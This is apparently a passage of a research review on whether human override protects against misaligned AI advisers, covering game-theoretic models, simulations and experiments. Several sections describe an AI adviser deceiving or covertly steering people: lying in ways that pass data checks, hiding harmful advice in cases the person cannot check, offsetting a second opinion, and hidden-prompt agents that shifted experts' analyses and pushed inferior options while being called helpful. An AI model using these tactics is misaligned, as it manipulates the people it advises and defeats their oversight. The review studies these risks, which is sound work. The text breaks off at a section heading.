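*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) models a designer who chooses what patient data an AI sees and, after hearing from it, decides whom to treat. The AI wants either exactly what the designer wants or exactly the opposite. The designer cannot tell which, and so lacks the knowledge that protected the judge and the patient.

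The designer knows from past data that a risky treatment would help 40% of patients. Treating a patient scores +1 if it helps and −1 if it doesn't, and leaving a patient untreated scores 0. Treating everyone would average −0.2 per patient, so without advice the designer treats nobody and scores 0.

Now the AI receives one further attribute of each patient, which divides them into groups of 40% and 60%. The designer does not know how the attribute relates to the need for treatment. The AI reports what share of each group needs treatment, and the designer treats any group where the reported share is at least half. Suppose that in truth everyone in the smaller group needs treatment and nobody in the larger group does:

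| Report | Reported need, smaller group | Reported need, larger group | Patients treated | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 100% | 0% | The 40% who need it | +0.4 |
| False | 0% | 67% | The 60% who do not | −0.6 |

The false report fits everything the designer knows, because two thirds of 60% is 40%, the right total. A designer who rejected only reports that contradicted the data would therefore accept both reports. Checking against established data limits how many patients the AI can say need treatment, but it does not show whether the AI has named the right ones.

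The −0.6 depends on two assumptions. First, the designer acts on any report that passes the check as if it were true, which the judge would never do. Second, the AI's aims are directly opposed to the designer's, and it knows the truth and happens to have received a perfectly informative attribute. An adviser with a modest commercial interest would not try to treat exactly the wrong people, so −0.6 is a worst case rather than a forecast. Fudenberg and Liang leave partial alignment and repeated advice to future work.

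Their remedy limits how many patients the AI can affect, and it does not depend on catching the lie. The designer chooses attributes that pick out only small groups. Suppose that 25% of patients need treatment and the AI sees only an attribute that separates 1% of patients from the other 99%. It can then cause at most 1% to be treated needlessly. To get the 99% treated, it would have to report that at least half of them need treatment, which the designer knows is false.

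In the 40% example, the designer has three main options:

| Option | What the AI can influence | Worst case | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | The full split into 40% and 60% | −0.6 | +0.4 |
| Hedge | A group of just under 20% | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| Distrust | Nothing | 0 | 0 |

The hedge works because the AI could get the other 80% treated only by reporting a total need above 40%. The best option depends on how much weight the designer puts on the worst case, which can be read as the probability that the AI is misaligned. Trust is best when that weight is below one third, the hedge when it is between one third and one half, and distrust when it is above one half. The AI has less room to lie when fewer than one third or more than two thirds of patients need treatment. The designer should then trust the AI fully if it is more likely aligned than not, and otherwise not trust it at all.

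This protection also limits the AI's benefits, because the AI cannot help any patient it is prevented from harming. In the example, the hedge cuts the worst loss by two thirds and the best gain by half.

### Placing bad advice where nobody can check it

An adviser can do something similar to a person who judges recommendations one at a time. The discriminating person in the background example rejects 20% of good advice and 60% of bad advice, for a gain of +0.32 per case. Suppose that they catch 60% of bad advice only where they have some means of checking it, and accept whatever they cannot check. A misaligned adviser could give good advice in the checkable cases and put all its harmful advice in the others. The rejection rate for bad advice then falls to zero:

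0.72 − 1.00 = −0.28

As before, 10% of the adviser's recommendations are harmful, and the person is no less careful, but the result is now worse than both baselines. The person rejects a fifth of the good advice and none of the harmful advice, so they do worse than the −0.10 from letting the AI act alone.

The adviser can eliminate the person's gain by moving only 53% of its harmful advice out of the person's reach, since each tenth it moves reduces the gain by 0.06. Beyond 70%, the person would do better under automation. The share of all recommendations that the person overrides drops from 24% to 18%, which a manager might take as a sign that the adviser has improved.

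People could defend themselves by refusing any advice they cannot check, but they often want advice precisely because they cannot check the matter themselves. If half of the good advice came in such cases, refusing it would leave a benefit of 0.36. An adviser that foresaw this policy would move its harmful advice back to the checkable cases, where 40% of it would get through and cause a loss of 0.40. The person would end at −0.04, far better than −0.28 but slightly worse than working alone. The defence also requires people to know which cases they cannot check.

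These figures depend on the adviser knowing where the person's blind spots are. Vigilance, in Carey and Everitt's sense, does not remove the problem, because the adviser chooses cases the person knows little about.

### An adviser that chooses the menu

Some advisers, such as search engines and film recommenders, choose which options a person sees without recommending any of them. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar and colleagues, 2025) studies such curators. The person in its model is noisy, meaning she sometimes misjudges which option she would like best.

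In one example, Alice can take three routes, and only the best is worth anything to her. When she chooses among all three, she picks the best 90% of the time and otherwise mistakes the second route for it. A map service that ranked the routes as she does would show her the best two, and she would still choose wrong 10% of the time. A misaligned service that ranked the third route above the second would happen to help her more. It would show her the first and the third, which she never confuses, so she would always choose correctly.

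Song and colleagues show when this holds more generally. A person gains if the curator swaps the places of two options she values least, but loses if it demotes the option she values most. When only one option has any value, the ideal curator puts it first and ranks the others in the reverse of her own order, so that she sees the best option beside the ones she is least likely to mistake for it.

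Misalignment that swaps two options in the middle of the ranking can help a reasonably accurate person if a much better option is also available and the swapped options differ enough for her to tell them apart. It hurts a person whose judgment is very noisy, and it hurts anyone when both swapped options are near the top, so misalignment about what matters most is still harmful.

The curator in this model shows the options that come out on top in its own ranking, which may include some randomness. It does not choose menus strategically. A curator that wanted to keep Alice off the best route could show her only the second and third, which would cut her chance of taking the best one from 90% to zero. If she rejected either option, she would be left with the other. An override protects her only if she can look beyond the menu, which is difficult if she went to the curator because there were too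 many options to examine.

When a curator serves many people, the menu that maximises total welfare can leave a minority worse off than if they had chosen alone. This can happen if 99% of users share one taste and 1% have the opposite taste. Occasionally varying the menu can help the minority, because people who value an unusual option tend to recognise it when it appears, and most others ignore it.

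### Several advisers with different aims

A person who cannot trust any single adviser might do better by consulting several. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) gives conditions under which someone with several misaligned advisers does almost as well as with one perfectly aligned adviser. The advisers can be AI companies with commercial interests, or AI systems whose training did not produce the intended goals.

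The main condition concerns the advisers as a group. Let *u* be the person's utility and *U*₁ to *U*ₖ the utilities of the *k* advisers, all depending on the person's action and the state of the world. There must be weights *w*₁ to *w*ₖ, none negative and adding up to 1, and a constant *c*, such that for every action and state:

|*w*₁*U*₁ + … + *w*ₖ*U*ₖ + *c* − *u*| ≤ ε

Some weighted average of the advisers' utilities (a point in their convex hull) must match the person's utility to within ε, apart from a constant. No single adviser's utility has to be close to the person's.

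Collina and colleagues illustrate this with a doctor who consults several medical AI systems, each backed by a drug company. Every system prefers better treatments, other things being equal, but also favours its own company's drugs. Suppose there are three companies, and each system adds 0.3 to its rating of its own company's drug. Averaging the three ratings adds 0.1 to every drug, which leaves the comparison between drugs as the doctor would want it.

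Biases that the advisers share do not cancel. If the doctor could also prescribe exercise, which earns the companies nothing, the average would favour drugs over exercise by 0.1. With equal weights and the best constant, ε would be 0.05. Adding more drug companies would reduce this bias, but adding more advisers that all wanted to sell drugs of any kind would not.

The first of their three results applies if a perfectly aligned adviser could lead the person to her best action. In any equilibrium, she then gets at least what that adviser would have given her, minus 2ε. The argument is short:

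1. In equilibrium, no adviser gains by switching to the behaviour of a perfectly aligned one.
2. If any adviser did switch, the person would learn her best action and take it, no matter which adviser had told her.
3. Every adviser therefore likes the equilibrium outcome at least as much as the outcome in which she does what is best for her, and so does any weighted average of the advisers.
4. One such average matches her own utility to within ε. Allowing for that misfit in both outcomes, she loses at most 2ε.

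Their second result assumes less about the aligned adviser, which must only be able to teach her roughly what each action is worth, but it requires her behaviour to be predictable. She reports her beliefs honestly during the conversations, then chooses better actions with higher probability instead of always taking the best. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used the same kind of noisy choice to model their human at the off switch, but here the noise is useful because it prevents a small difference in what she learns from causing a large change in what she does.

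In the third result, the person evaluates all the advisers and then uses only the one that serves her best on average, so the advisers compete to be chosen. The guarantee still needs the convex-hull condition, but it needs no further assumption about how information is distributed between her and the advisers.

All three results assume that each adviser commits to fixed rules for conversing before the person arrives. The first and third also assume that the person knows these rules well enough to respond optimally, as the judge did. The advisers all have the same information and act separately. An equilibrium only rules out gains that one adviser could make by changing its rules while the others keep theirs, so the argument does not cover advisers that collude.

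Collina and colleagues tested the convex-hull condition on three datasets. In the first test, a language model with a handwritten prompt stood in for the human, and its judgments of 1,000 ethical scenarios were the target. Up to 100 rewordings of that prompt produced AI judges that differed slightly from the target. In the second, the target was the average rating that people had given to films, and the AI judges again came from variations of one prompt. In the third, the target was real people's survey answers, and language models' answers served as the advisers. In each test, the best weighted average of the AIs came substantially closer to the target than the best single AI.

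Rewording a prompt creates scattered errors, which averaging removes well, so the condition is fairly easy to meet in the first two tests. It is harder to meet in the survey data because neither the people nor the models were built to match each other. All three tests show only whether a good average exists. In separate simulations, the researchers computed equilibria for a simple version of the game in which the person picks one adviser. The person always did at least as well as the theory predicted, and sometimes much better. The simulated advisers were utility tables, not deployed AI systems.

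### An adviser that expects a second opinion

Competition helped because the person understood how the advisers behaved. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, Liu and Sinchaisri (2026) model a person who takes advice at face value, and find that an adviser can often neutralise a second opinion. The person receives a figure from an adviser and may also ask a personal AI assistant for one. She then averages what she receives with her own initial guess, giving more weight to the sources she trusts more. The adviser can predict what figure the assistant will give, perhaps by asking it the same question, but does not know whether she will consult it.

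Suppose that a homeowner is estimating the cost of a repair. The true cost is 100, which is also her own guess and the assistant's answer, and she gives all sources equal weight. A contractor wants her to settle on 120. The contractor's best figure depends on how likely she is to ask the assistant:

| Chance that she asks | Contractor's figure | Her estimate if she does not ask | Her estimate if she asks |
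|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 140 | 120 | – |
| 50% | 146 | 123 | 115 |
| 100% | 160 | – | 120 |

If she always asks, she ends up exactly where she would have been without the assistant, because the contractor has raised the figure to offset it. If she asks half the time, a single figure cannot suit both situations, but her estimate still averages about 119. With *p* as the chance that she asks, *t* as her trust in the assistant relative to her combined trust in the adviser and herself, *r* as the adviser's target and *s* as the assistant's figure, the adviser's average squared miss is:

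*p*(1 − *p*)*t*² / [(1 − *p*)(1 + *t*)² + *p*] × (*r* − *s*)²

This is zero when she never asks and when she always asks. In the homeowner's case, where *t* is one half, it peaks when she asks 60% of the time. It also rises with *t*, so an assistant that she trusts much more than the adviser is harder to offset, as long as the adviser is unsure whether she will consult it.

An adviser that can only partly predict the assistant's answer offsets the part it can predict and misses its target by more. But if the homeowner always asks the assistant, random variation in its answers only scatters her estimates around 120 and does not bring them back to 100. She benefits only if the part the adviser failed to predict contains real information about the cost. The adviser may also be penalised for departing from some reference figure, which pulls its recommendation back towards that figure.

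Liu and Sinchaisri also ran an online forecasting game in which 69 participants played city managers and saw prepared recommendations with labels such as "enterprise AI" or "personal AI". When participants saw both kinds of AI advice, they gave weight to each and kept about a third of the weight on their own first forecast, which fits the averaging in the model. When they had to type a code within a time limit to see the personal AI's advice, some never tried and others failed. A simple form of counteraction, designed to cancel the personal AI's errors, lowered the average error of the final forecasts but did not eliminate it. This result supports the mechanism, which works equally well whether the adviser aims at the truth or at 120, but it is not evidence that a misaligned adviser deceived anyone.

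The contractor succeeds only if the homeowner treats 160 as an honest estimate with some random error, however far it is from everything else she has heard. A homeowner who knew the contractor's target and method could work backwards from 160 to 100. The contractor would then have reason to change the method, and the situation would again be one of cheap talk, in which she cannot trust any exact figure.

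## Simulations with a modelled human

The homeowner in the last example combined advice by a fixed rule, which let the contractor steer her estimate. The modelled person in a simulation also follows a fixed rule, but a computer works through many decisions, so researchers can study tasks too complicated to solve on paper. They still have to write the rule by which the simulated person accepts or rejects advice.

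### An assistant that learns from refusals

The claim that advice can reduce the harm from misalignment comes from De Peuter and Kaski, who tested their assistant on two simulated tasks. The assistant knows which actions are possible and what they lead to, but not the person's goals or biases, and the person cannot spell these out. It works in a loop:

1. It starts with a large set of guesses about the person. Each guess combines a possible goal with a possible bias and has a probability attached.
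2. It draws from these guesses hundreds of thousands of times. For each draw, it simulates how such a person would react to various suggestions and what would follow.
3. It suggests the action that promises the person the highest total reward over the next few steps. This calculation includes the value of what the person's reaction would reveal.
4. The person acts, with or without following the suggestion. The assistant then raises the probability of the guesses that made this action likely and lowers the others.

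The simulated person first picks an action *a* of their own, usually but not always a good one. They then compare it with the suggested action *a*′ and switch with this probability:

P(switch) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β₂[*Q*(*a*′) − *Q*(*a*)]))

*Q* is how valuable an action looks to the person, and β₂ measures how reliably they choose the better-looking of two actions. A larger β₂ means less noise, whereas a larger β in the off-switch game meant more. With β₂ at 20, a typical value in the first task, the person accepts 88% of suggestions that look better than their own choice by 0.1, 12% of those that look worse by 0.1, and 2% of those that look worse by 0.2.

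In the first task, a simulated person plans a 12-hour day trip, choosing among 100 places of interest and weighing enjoyment against admission fees. They judge by eye how each change would affect the route, and about half of the simulated people refuse to consider any place more than 500 metres from their current route. De Peuter and Kaski compared advice against no assistance and three kinds of automation. One watched the person for a while and then took over, one first asked the person to compare sample trips, and one acted by default but could hand back control when unsure.

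Over 75 runs, advice produced significantly better trips than all of these from 18 interactions onwards. It started slowly because the trip began empty and only the person could add to it. A hybrid assistant that could also edit the trip directly was ahead from 8 interactions. It could add distant places that the person would have refused to consider, but the person could not interrupt it if it edited badly. Refusal therefore blocked good suggestions as well as bad ones in this task. In 50 further runs without the 500-metre habit, advice was ahead after 9 interactions and direct editing brought no significant benefit.

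In the second task, the person manages an inventory of three products with uncertain demand. Unsold goods cost money to store, while shortages drive customers away. The simulated person tends to expect either too much demand or too little. These are the average rewards over 20 runs of 50 decisions each:

| Method | Reward |
|---|---|
| No assistance | 123.7 |
| Automation that can hand back control | 163.1 |
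| Watching the person, then automating (best result) | 165.6 |
| Advice combined with automation | 175.0 |
| Advice alone | 185.5 |
| Automation with the person's true reward function | 187.6 |

Advice achieved 97% of the improvement that automation would have brought if the system had been given exactly what the person wanted, but only when the person made all 50 decisions. When the person could make only a few, automating immediately from the assistant's initial guesses worked better. From 19 decisions to nearly 50, the hybrid was best.

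### What the comparison leaves out

These results favour advice, but they do not isolate the effect of being able to reject it, because the rival methods also differ from the assistant in how they learn and when they act. In the inventory task, the system that could hand back control never did so. A direct test would keep the same assistant and the same suggestions but make the person accept every one, and De Peuter and Kaski did not run one. They found that their assistant inferred people's goals slightly better than its rivals did, but considered the difference too small to explain its lead. They credited much of the rest of the lead to people ignoring bad advice, which is a plausible explanation that the experiment does not establish.

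Their condition, that the person must be likely to reject bad advice, held in these experiments because they built it into the simulated person. In the day-trip task, they made β₂ ten times as large as the equivalent number for the person's own first choice, reasoning that comparing two options is easier than choosing among many. The person's judgment is also independent of the adviser by design, because the person judges every suggestion by their true goals and nothing the assistant suggests changes how valuable an action looks.

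The same assumption affects how De Peuter and Kaski interpret acceptance rates. In the day-trip task, the acceptance rate rose sharply over the first five interactions. After only two interactions, the assistant could tell with 95% accuracy whether the person had the 500-metre habit. Later the rate fell, probably because few worthwhile additions remained. De Peuter and Kaski take low acceptance to mean poor advice because they know that their simulated person rejects poor advice. With a real person, low acceptance might instead mean that the person is rejecting good advice, and high acceptance might mean that the person is accepting bad advice.

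### Shoppers who sometimes ignore their AI

Recommendations can serve other people's interests even if the AI has no such aim. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) simulates an AI shopping agent that chooses among six products for consumers. The platform ranks the products, and the sellers describe them and bid for prominence. Both learn by trial and error what earns them the most.

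The shopping agent is a formula rather than a real language model. It gives some weight to quality and price but much more to a product's position in the list, in line with tests of older models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1. The platform learns to sell the top positions, and the agent's choices come to serve the platform more than the shopper. Consumer surplus, the quality of the chosen product minus its price, falls 37.1%, from 0.303 in a fair market to 0.191.

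Affonso then let consumers override the agent. With probability *p*, a consumer ignores the recommendation and buys the highest-quality product instead.

| Chance of an override (*p*) | Harm to consumers | Reduction in harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.1% | – |
| 0.1 | 33.7% | 9% |
| 0.2 | 29.7% | 20% |
| 0.3 | 24.5% | 34% |
| 0.4 | 19.9% | 46% |
| 0.5 | 15.1% | 59% |

Affonso concludes that human oversight is not enough as the main defence, since considerable harm remains even when consumers override half of all recommendations. Yet the model's assumptions favour overriding. Consumers reject good and bad recommendations equally often, like the indiscriminate person in the worked example, but each time they reject one they get the best product on the market. That product has a quality of 0.90 and a price of 0.49, for a surplus of 0.41, well above the 0.303 that consumers average by following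 the agent in a fair market. They would therefore do best to override every time, but consumers who could find the best product this easily would not need a shopping agent.

This also explains how overriding half the recommendations can remove more than half of the harm. Affonso's percentages appear to compare each market with a fair one in which consumers override equally often. If half of all purchases are overrides and the agent's recommendations don't change, the average surplus is about 0.30 in the exploited market and 0.36 in the fair one, a gap of about 16%, which is close to the published 15.1%. Compared with the original fair market, these consumers would have lost almost nothing.

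The result depends on how well consumers choose when they override the agent. If they picked one of the six products at random, their average surplus would be about 0.14, less than the 0.191 they get from the exploited agent, so each override would make them worse off on average. Real shoppers presumably do better than chance, but they see the same rankings and sales descriptions that misled the agent, and comparing products takes time.

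The model is too pessimistic in one respect, because a shopper who could recognise the worst recommendations would gain more from the same number of overrides. Even so, Affonso eliminated the harm by removing the agent's biases, which worked better than any override rate in the table.

### When following only some of the advice is worse

Overriding can also backfire when decisions depend on one another. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) models a person who follows each recommendation with a fixed probability and otherwise does what they usually do. In this model, even rare departures from the advice can lead to much worse results than always following it or always ignoring it.

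Suppose, for example, that a treatment has two steps. Following the AI's plan at both steps is worth +10, and usual practice at both is worth +5. Mixing the two is worth −20, because the second step of one plan is dangerous after the first step of the other. A doctor who follows each recommendation 90% of the time averages:

0.81 × 10 + 0.01 × 5 − 0.18 × 20 = 4.55

The doctor would have done better without the AI, although its plan was excellent and the doctor rarely departed from it. An adviser that accounts for the doctor's habit should recommend usual practice at both steps, which yields a value of 5. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet give a method for computing recommendations that allow for such habits. *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) adds the option of giving no advice, so that a system can learn to give advice only when it matters most.

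### Withholding advice that people would misuse

*Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* (Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang, 2022) applies selective advising to separate yes-or-no decisions. Its adviser, TeamRules, learns simple if-then rules from records of a person's past decisions and of when they accepted advice that contradicted their own judgment. While learning the rules, it gives most weight to cases in which the person is likely to accept advice. It advises only if a rule covers the case and the predicted chance of acceptance is at least 50%.

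Wolczynski and colleagues tested it with three kinds of simulated user. The rational user accepts advice on the types of case where they often go wrong and rejects it where they are reliable. The irrational user does the opposite, and the neutral user is in between. On data about loan applications, with no cost for the time spent considering advice, the users made these shares of decisions wrongly:

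| Simulated user | Without advice | With advice on every case | With TeamRules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 22.9% | 10.0% | 11.1% |
| Neutral | 22.9% | 24.1% | 21.1% |
| Irrational | 22.0% | 41.2% | 22.0% |

The irrational user could reject any recommendation, but constant advice still nearly doubled their errors. In this simulation, they accept advice only on cases they would have decided correctly without it, so advice can only hurt them. TeamRules protected them by giving no advice, which left their error rate unchanged on all five datasets.

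These tests gave TeamRules perfect information about the user's habits. When it had to learn them from limited data, it could perform worse. It still generally did better than a selective method that ignored those habits, even when its predictions of whether the user would accept advice were only 60% to 85% accurate, depending on the kind of user.

A later version, which Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024) describe in *The Value of AI Advice*, allows for the fact that people are more likely to accept advice when the AI seems confident and they are not. It gives advice only when the expected benefit exceeds the cost of the expert's time. If both kinds of error cost 1, *q* is the probability that the AI is right when it contradicts the expert, and α is the cost of considering the contradiction, the condition simplifies to:

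P(accept) × (2*q* − 1) > α

If the expert accepts half of such advice and α is 0.1, the AI should give advice only when it is more than 60% likely to be right.

In simulations on heart disease, loans and staff departures, an adviser trained only for accuracy often left experts worse off than if they had worked alone, even where it was more accurate than they were. The selective adviser either helped or avoided most of the loss. In one case, a simulated doctor diagnosed 90% of men correctly but only 60% of women, and was 97.5% confident about both. Most patients were men, but 65% of the times the selective adviser contradicted the doctor, the patient was a woman. It also learned to give more accurate and more confident advice about women, which the doctor was nearly twice as likely to accept as advice from the conventional system.

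In another case, the scoring weighted a missed disease three times as heavily as a false diagnosis. The selective adviser prevented 70% of the simulated doctor's missed diagnoses, but it also persuaded the doctor to diagnose the disease in many healthy patients. Total errors rose by 17.6%, but the weighted score improved. Whether the patients were better off depends on whether they would accept those weights.

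The method does not require the weights to reflect the aims of the people being advised. If a clinic gave extra weight to profitable treatments, the same procedure would recommend them when the doctor was likely to accept and give no advice when the doctor was likely to object. Selective advising therefore protects people from their own poor use of advice only if the adviser shares their aims.

*Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) tested a learned policy that shows advice selectively. Real participants classified images and emails, and the policy helped them more when they followed the advice.

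### When the researcher supplies the acceptance rule

The choice of rule can determine in advance whether an override is useful. *When not to help* (2025), a model of when an AI should withhold advice, assumes that the advice is always correct, so rejecting it can never improve a decision. In Affonso's market, rejecting a recommendation can never lead to a worse purchase, because consumers who do so always get the best product. Neither simulation can therefore show how often a real person's refusals would help.

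De Peuter and Kaski's rule is more realistic than either of these, but it protects the person only if they judge suggestions accurately. Suppose a suggestion would leave the person worse off by 0.5 and β₂ is again 20. A person who sees its true value will almost never accept it. If the assistant can make it look 0.4 better than it is, they accept it 12% of the time, and if it can make it look 0.6 better, they accept it 88% of the time. A larger β₂ makes a person more likely to reject bad advice that looks bad, but also more likely to accept bad advice that looks good. The simulation doesn't test this because its assistant cannot alter how suggestions look.

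Simulations are still useful for comparing designs on the same simulated person and for finding conditions under which a safeguard fails. The example of the irrational user proves that the power to refuse is not enough by itself, whether or not many people behave that way. But researchers cannot use the simulations to estimate how often people reject harmful advice, because they either chose that rate or chose the formula that produces it. Only experiments with people can measure it, and they need to measure the rejection of good and harmful advice separately, because the rational and irrational users could have the same overall acceptance rate.

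## Experiments with advisers given a hidden preference

Researchers usually study bad advice by making software give wrong recommendations in some cases and counting how often people follow them. A misaligned adviser, however, argues for one outcome and can answer objections, while these planted mistakes don't favor any particular outcome.

A smaller group of experiments, most from 2026, gives the AI adviser a goal and hides it from the person being advised. Because the researchers chose the goal, they can measure how far the adviser moves people toward it. These experiments come closest to testing whether human override protects against misaligned advice. However, the goal still comes from a written instruction, so the adviser is more like an assistant that a company has told to push a product than one that acquired strange goals in training.

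### Measuring deference without a right answer

Studies of overreliance, which means accepting AI advice too often, usually count how often people accept wrong advice or reject right advice, so researchers need to know the correct answer. Much expert work has no known correct answer, and a person who agrees with the AI, such as a recruiter who accepts a hiring tool's list, may or may not have deferred to it.

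Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, a paper that Anthropic published in October 2026, get round this with a coin. Each decision in their experiment has two defensible options, A and B, and a coin flip determines which one the AI argues for. This randomly assigned preference is the AI's lean. Only chance separates the people whose AI leans towards A from those whose AI leans towards B, so the two groups should choose A about equally often unless the lean affects them:

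effect of the lean = P(chooses A | AI leans to A) − P(chooses A | AI leans to B)

The effect is 0 if people ignore the AI and 1 if they always follow it. If option A is popular regardless of the AI's advice, that raises both terms and cancels out in the difference. With groups of equal size, the share of people who choose the option the AI favors is (1 + effect) / 2, which is 50% when the effect is 0.

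An effect of 0.72 means that at least 72% of choices would have gone the other way if the coin flip that set the AI's preference had. If nobody reacts against the AI, the other 28% would have been the same either way, and half of those match the AI's preference by chance. Adding that 14% to the 72% means 86% of choices match the AI's preference. Herdagdelen and colleagues found these numbers.

### Fifty analysts and a farming cooperative

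The 50 participants were practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effect of a measure. Each worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to advise a fictional farming cooperative. The cooperative ran a subsidised advisory service for farms and had to either extend it to everyone or end it. Its board wanted productivity to rise by about 3–4%, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026).

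Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, reproduces the options. Four decisions shaped the analysis, and the fifth was the recommendation itself.

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per operating cost |
| How to compare farms | Adjust productivity levels for other differences between farms | Compare changes over time (difference-in-differences) |
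| Which farms to assess | The full membership | Enrolled farms only |
| How to weight farms | By production | Each farm equally |
| What to recommend | Roll out | Discontinue |

A hidden prompt told the agent which option to favor in each decision. According to KIberblick's German report *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the prompt also told the agent to stay honest, not to alter the data, and to change its mind if the data clearly supported the other option. The agent therefore made a fair case for only one side. It rarely mentioned why a competent analyst might choose the other option, and participants often did not ask. In 39% of decisions, they neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

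On the four analytical decisions, participants followed the lean 86% of the time. The lean had a much smaller effect on the recommendation, 17 percentage points, which puts a little under 60% of recommendations on the agent's side. The p-value was 0.069, above the usual cut-off of 0.05, meaning that a gap at least this large would occur about 7% of the time if the lean had no effect. The result is compatible with no effect and also with one about twice as large, partly because each participant made only one recommendation but four analytical decisions. Herdagdelen and colleagues also looked at recommendations that did not fit the participant's own estimate. The lean made these 23 percentage points more likely, but chance again could not be ruled out (p = 0.110).

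By the time they wrote a recommendation, participants had an estimate to compare with the board's threshold, which presumably reduced the influence of the agent's opinion. But the estimate depended on the four earlier decisions. For example, if the service taught farms to harvest the same amount with less spending on fertiliser, yield per operating cost would rise but yield per hectare would not, so the choice of measure could determine whether the service cleared the threshold. In an exploratory analysis, which way participants leaned on the four analytical decisions was enough to predict 82% of the recommendations. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time, or for about ten fewer of the 50 participants.

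A manager who reserved the final decision for a human would have missed most of this influence. The analysts made that decision fairly independently of the agent, but they had already let it determine the inputs.

### People who had already taken a side

It is unsurprising when someone with no opinion follows an adviser's preference. In 77% of decisions, the agent stated its preference before the participant had taken a position, and Herdagdelen and colleagues think that many participants had no view of their own by then. KIberblick compares this with anchoring, the tendency of a first number or proposal to pull later judgments towards it.

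Some participants, though, stated a choice before the agent gave its advice. When the agent disagreed with them, 60% gave up their choice and switched to its side. Disagreement raised the chance of switching by 53 percentage points compared with agreement, which implies that only about 7% switched when the agent agreed with them. These figures probably rest on a few dozen decisions, since participants so seldom spoke first.

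IT之家 reports that research experience, self-rated expertise, education and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the adviser's influence. With 50 participants, the study could have missed a moderate difference between novices and veterans, but it is unlikely to have missed a group of experts who were unaffected.

### What the analysts reported afterwards

After the task, participants remembered most of their decisions correctly. When asked to justify them, 77% repeated arguments that the agent had made, some almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Just over half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. None suspected that the agent's preferences had been set in advance, and those who had followed the agent's preference every time were as confident in their recommendation as the other participants.

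Participants who repeated the agent's argument had not necessarily given in to it. Someone who found the case for yield per hectare convincing would naturally use it later, and might see no more need to credit the agent than a textbook. Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether participants were persuaded or simply went along, and a supervisor reading the justifications could not tell which had happened. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that the agent does the work while the expert decides what to measure and how to read ambiguous evidence. The written justifications would have seemed to confirm that assumption here, although a coin flip had determined most of the analysis.

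### How much it cost to defer

The experiment included no harmful advice, so it cannot show how often people would reject it. Both options were defensible and the agent argued honestly, so analysts lost little by following it, and checking the alternative would have taken time. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, a judge who is exactly undecided after seeing the evidence does what the prosecutor prefers, and many analysts may have done the same. The experiment measures how readily people let an AI decide between options they find about equally good. The 60% who abandoned a stated position show that some of the deference went further than that, but even they may not have been confident in their first view.

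Participants also had good reason to trust the agent in general. Of the analyses done without AI, 55% had serious flaws in method or code, and the median time was 90 minutes. With the agent, 6% had serious flaws and the median time was 65 minutes. All 50 participants in the trial had an agent, so this comparison was not randomized, and other differences may explain part of the gap. Still, a gap of this size suggests that the cooperative was better served with the agent than without it. An analyst who has watched the agent write sound code may then also trust it on what to measure, even though sound code is no evidence that the agent's preference suits the client.

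Herdagdelen and colleagues registered their analysis plan in a public archive only after the first 17 participants had started. Registration is meant to stop researchers from choosing their tests after seeing the data, so registering late gives less assurance. The timing matters more for the borderline result on the recommendation, because no choice of test could plausibly have produced an effect of 72 points. The experiment also used a single task with synthetic data. The participants knew the methods but not farming, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience as analysts. People working on a familiar subject might have resisted more.

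### An adviser told to promote a worse option

Deference can harm people when one option is worse than another. Sabour, Liu and colleagues tested this case with 233 participants and three kinds of AI adviser. The abstract and results section of their 2025 preprint gave different percentages for some of the financial conditions. The figures below are from the final version, which *PNAS* published in September 2026 and Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) summarises.

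The participants made either financial decisions, such as which fitness tracker or weight-loss medication to buy, or emotional ones, such as how to handle criticism at work or a fight with a close friend. Each decision had four options, one that was best in the given scenario and three that were worse in recognisable ways. For example, a worse product might not exist or might lock the buyer into a subscription. The worse responses to emotional problems included avoidance and self-blame.

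The first of three AI advisers was neutral and tried to help the person. The second had a hidden aim, set out in its prompt as a score: 100 points if the person ended up preferring one particular inferior option, 50 for either of the other inferior options and 0 for the best one. The third had the same aim and a set of established influence tactics. All three had the person's personality profile, and each conversation lasted at least ten turns.

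Participants rated the options before and after talking to the adviser. The first ratings show their unaided preferences, and the changes in ratings after talking to the neutral adviser show how much an ordinary conversation would have shifted those preferences. A before-and-after comparison alone could not have separated that shift from the effect of the hidden aim.

Compared with the neutral adviser, the two misaligned ones multiplied the odds of preferring the inferior option by roughly 5 to 8. For example, if 20% of people would otherwise have preferred that option, multiplying the odds by 5 would raise the share to 56%. The measured shift reached 38 percentage points in the financial scenarios and 20 in the emotional ones. The influence tactics added no reliable effect beyond that of a plain instruction to promote the option, so a company would not need expertise in manipulation to get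 this result.

Most participants still called the misaligned advisers helpful:

| Adviser | Called helpful, financial decisions | Called helpful, emotional decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 97.5% | 87.2% |
| Hidden aim | 86.8% | 86.5% |
| Hidden aim and influence tactics | 78.9% | 75.6% |

The percentages are consistent with six groups of about 39 people each, so a gap of eight points is about three people. In the emotional scenarios, the first two ratings are nearly identical, so a satisfaction survey could not have distinguished the neutral adviser from the one steering people towards self-blame. Some participants did remark, unprompted, that the adviser might have ulterior motives.

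The choices were hypothetical, and a person spending their own money might have looked up the fitness tracker and found that it did not exist. The researchers also decided which option was best, a judgment that is fairly safe for an invented product but more debatable for a quarrel between friends.

### Doctors steered towards harm

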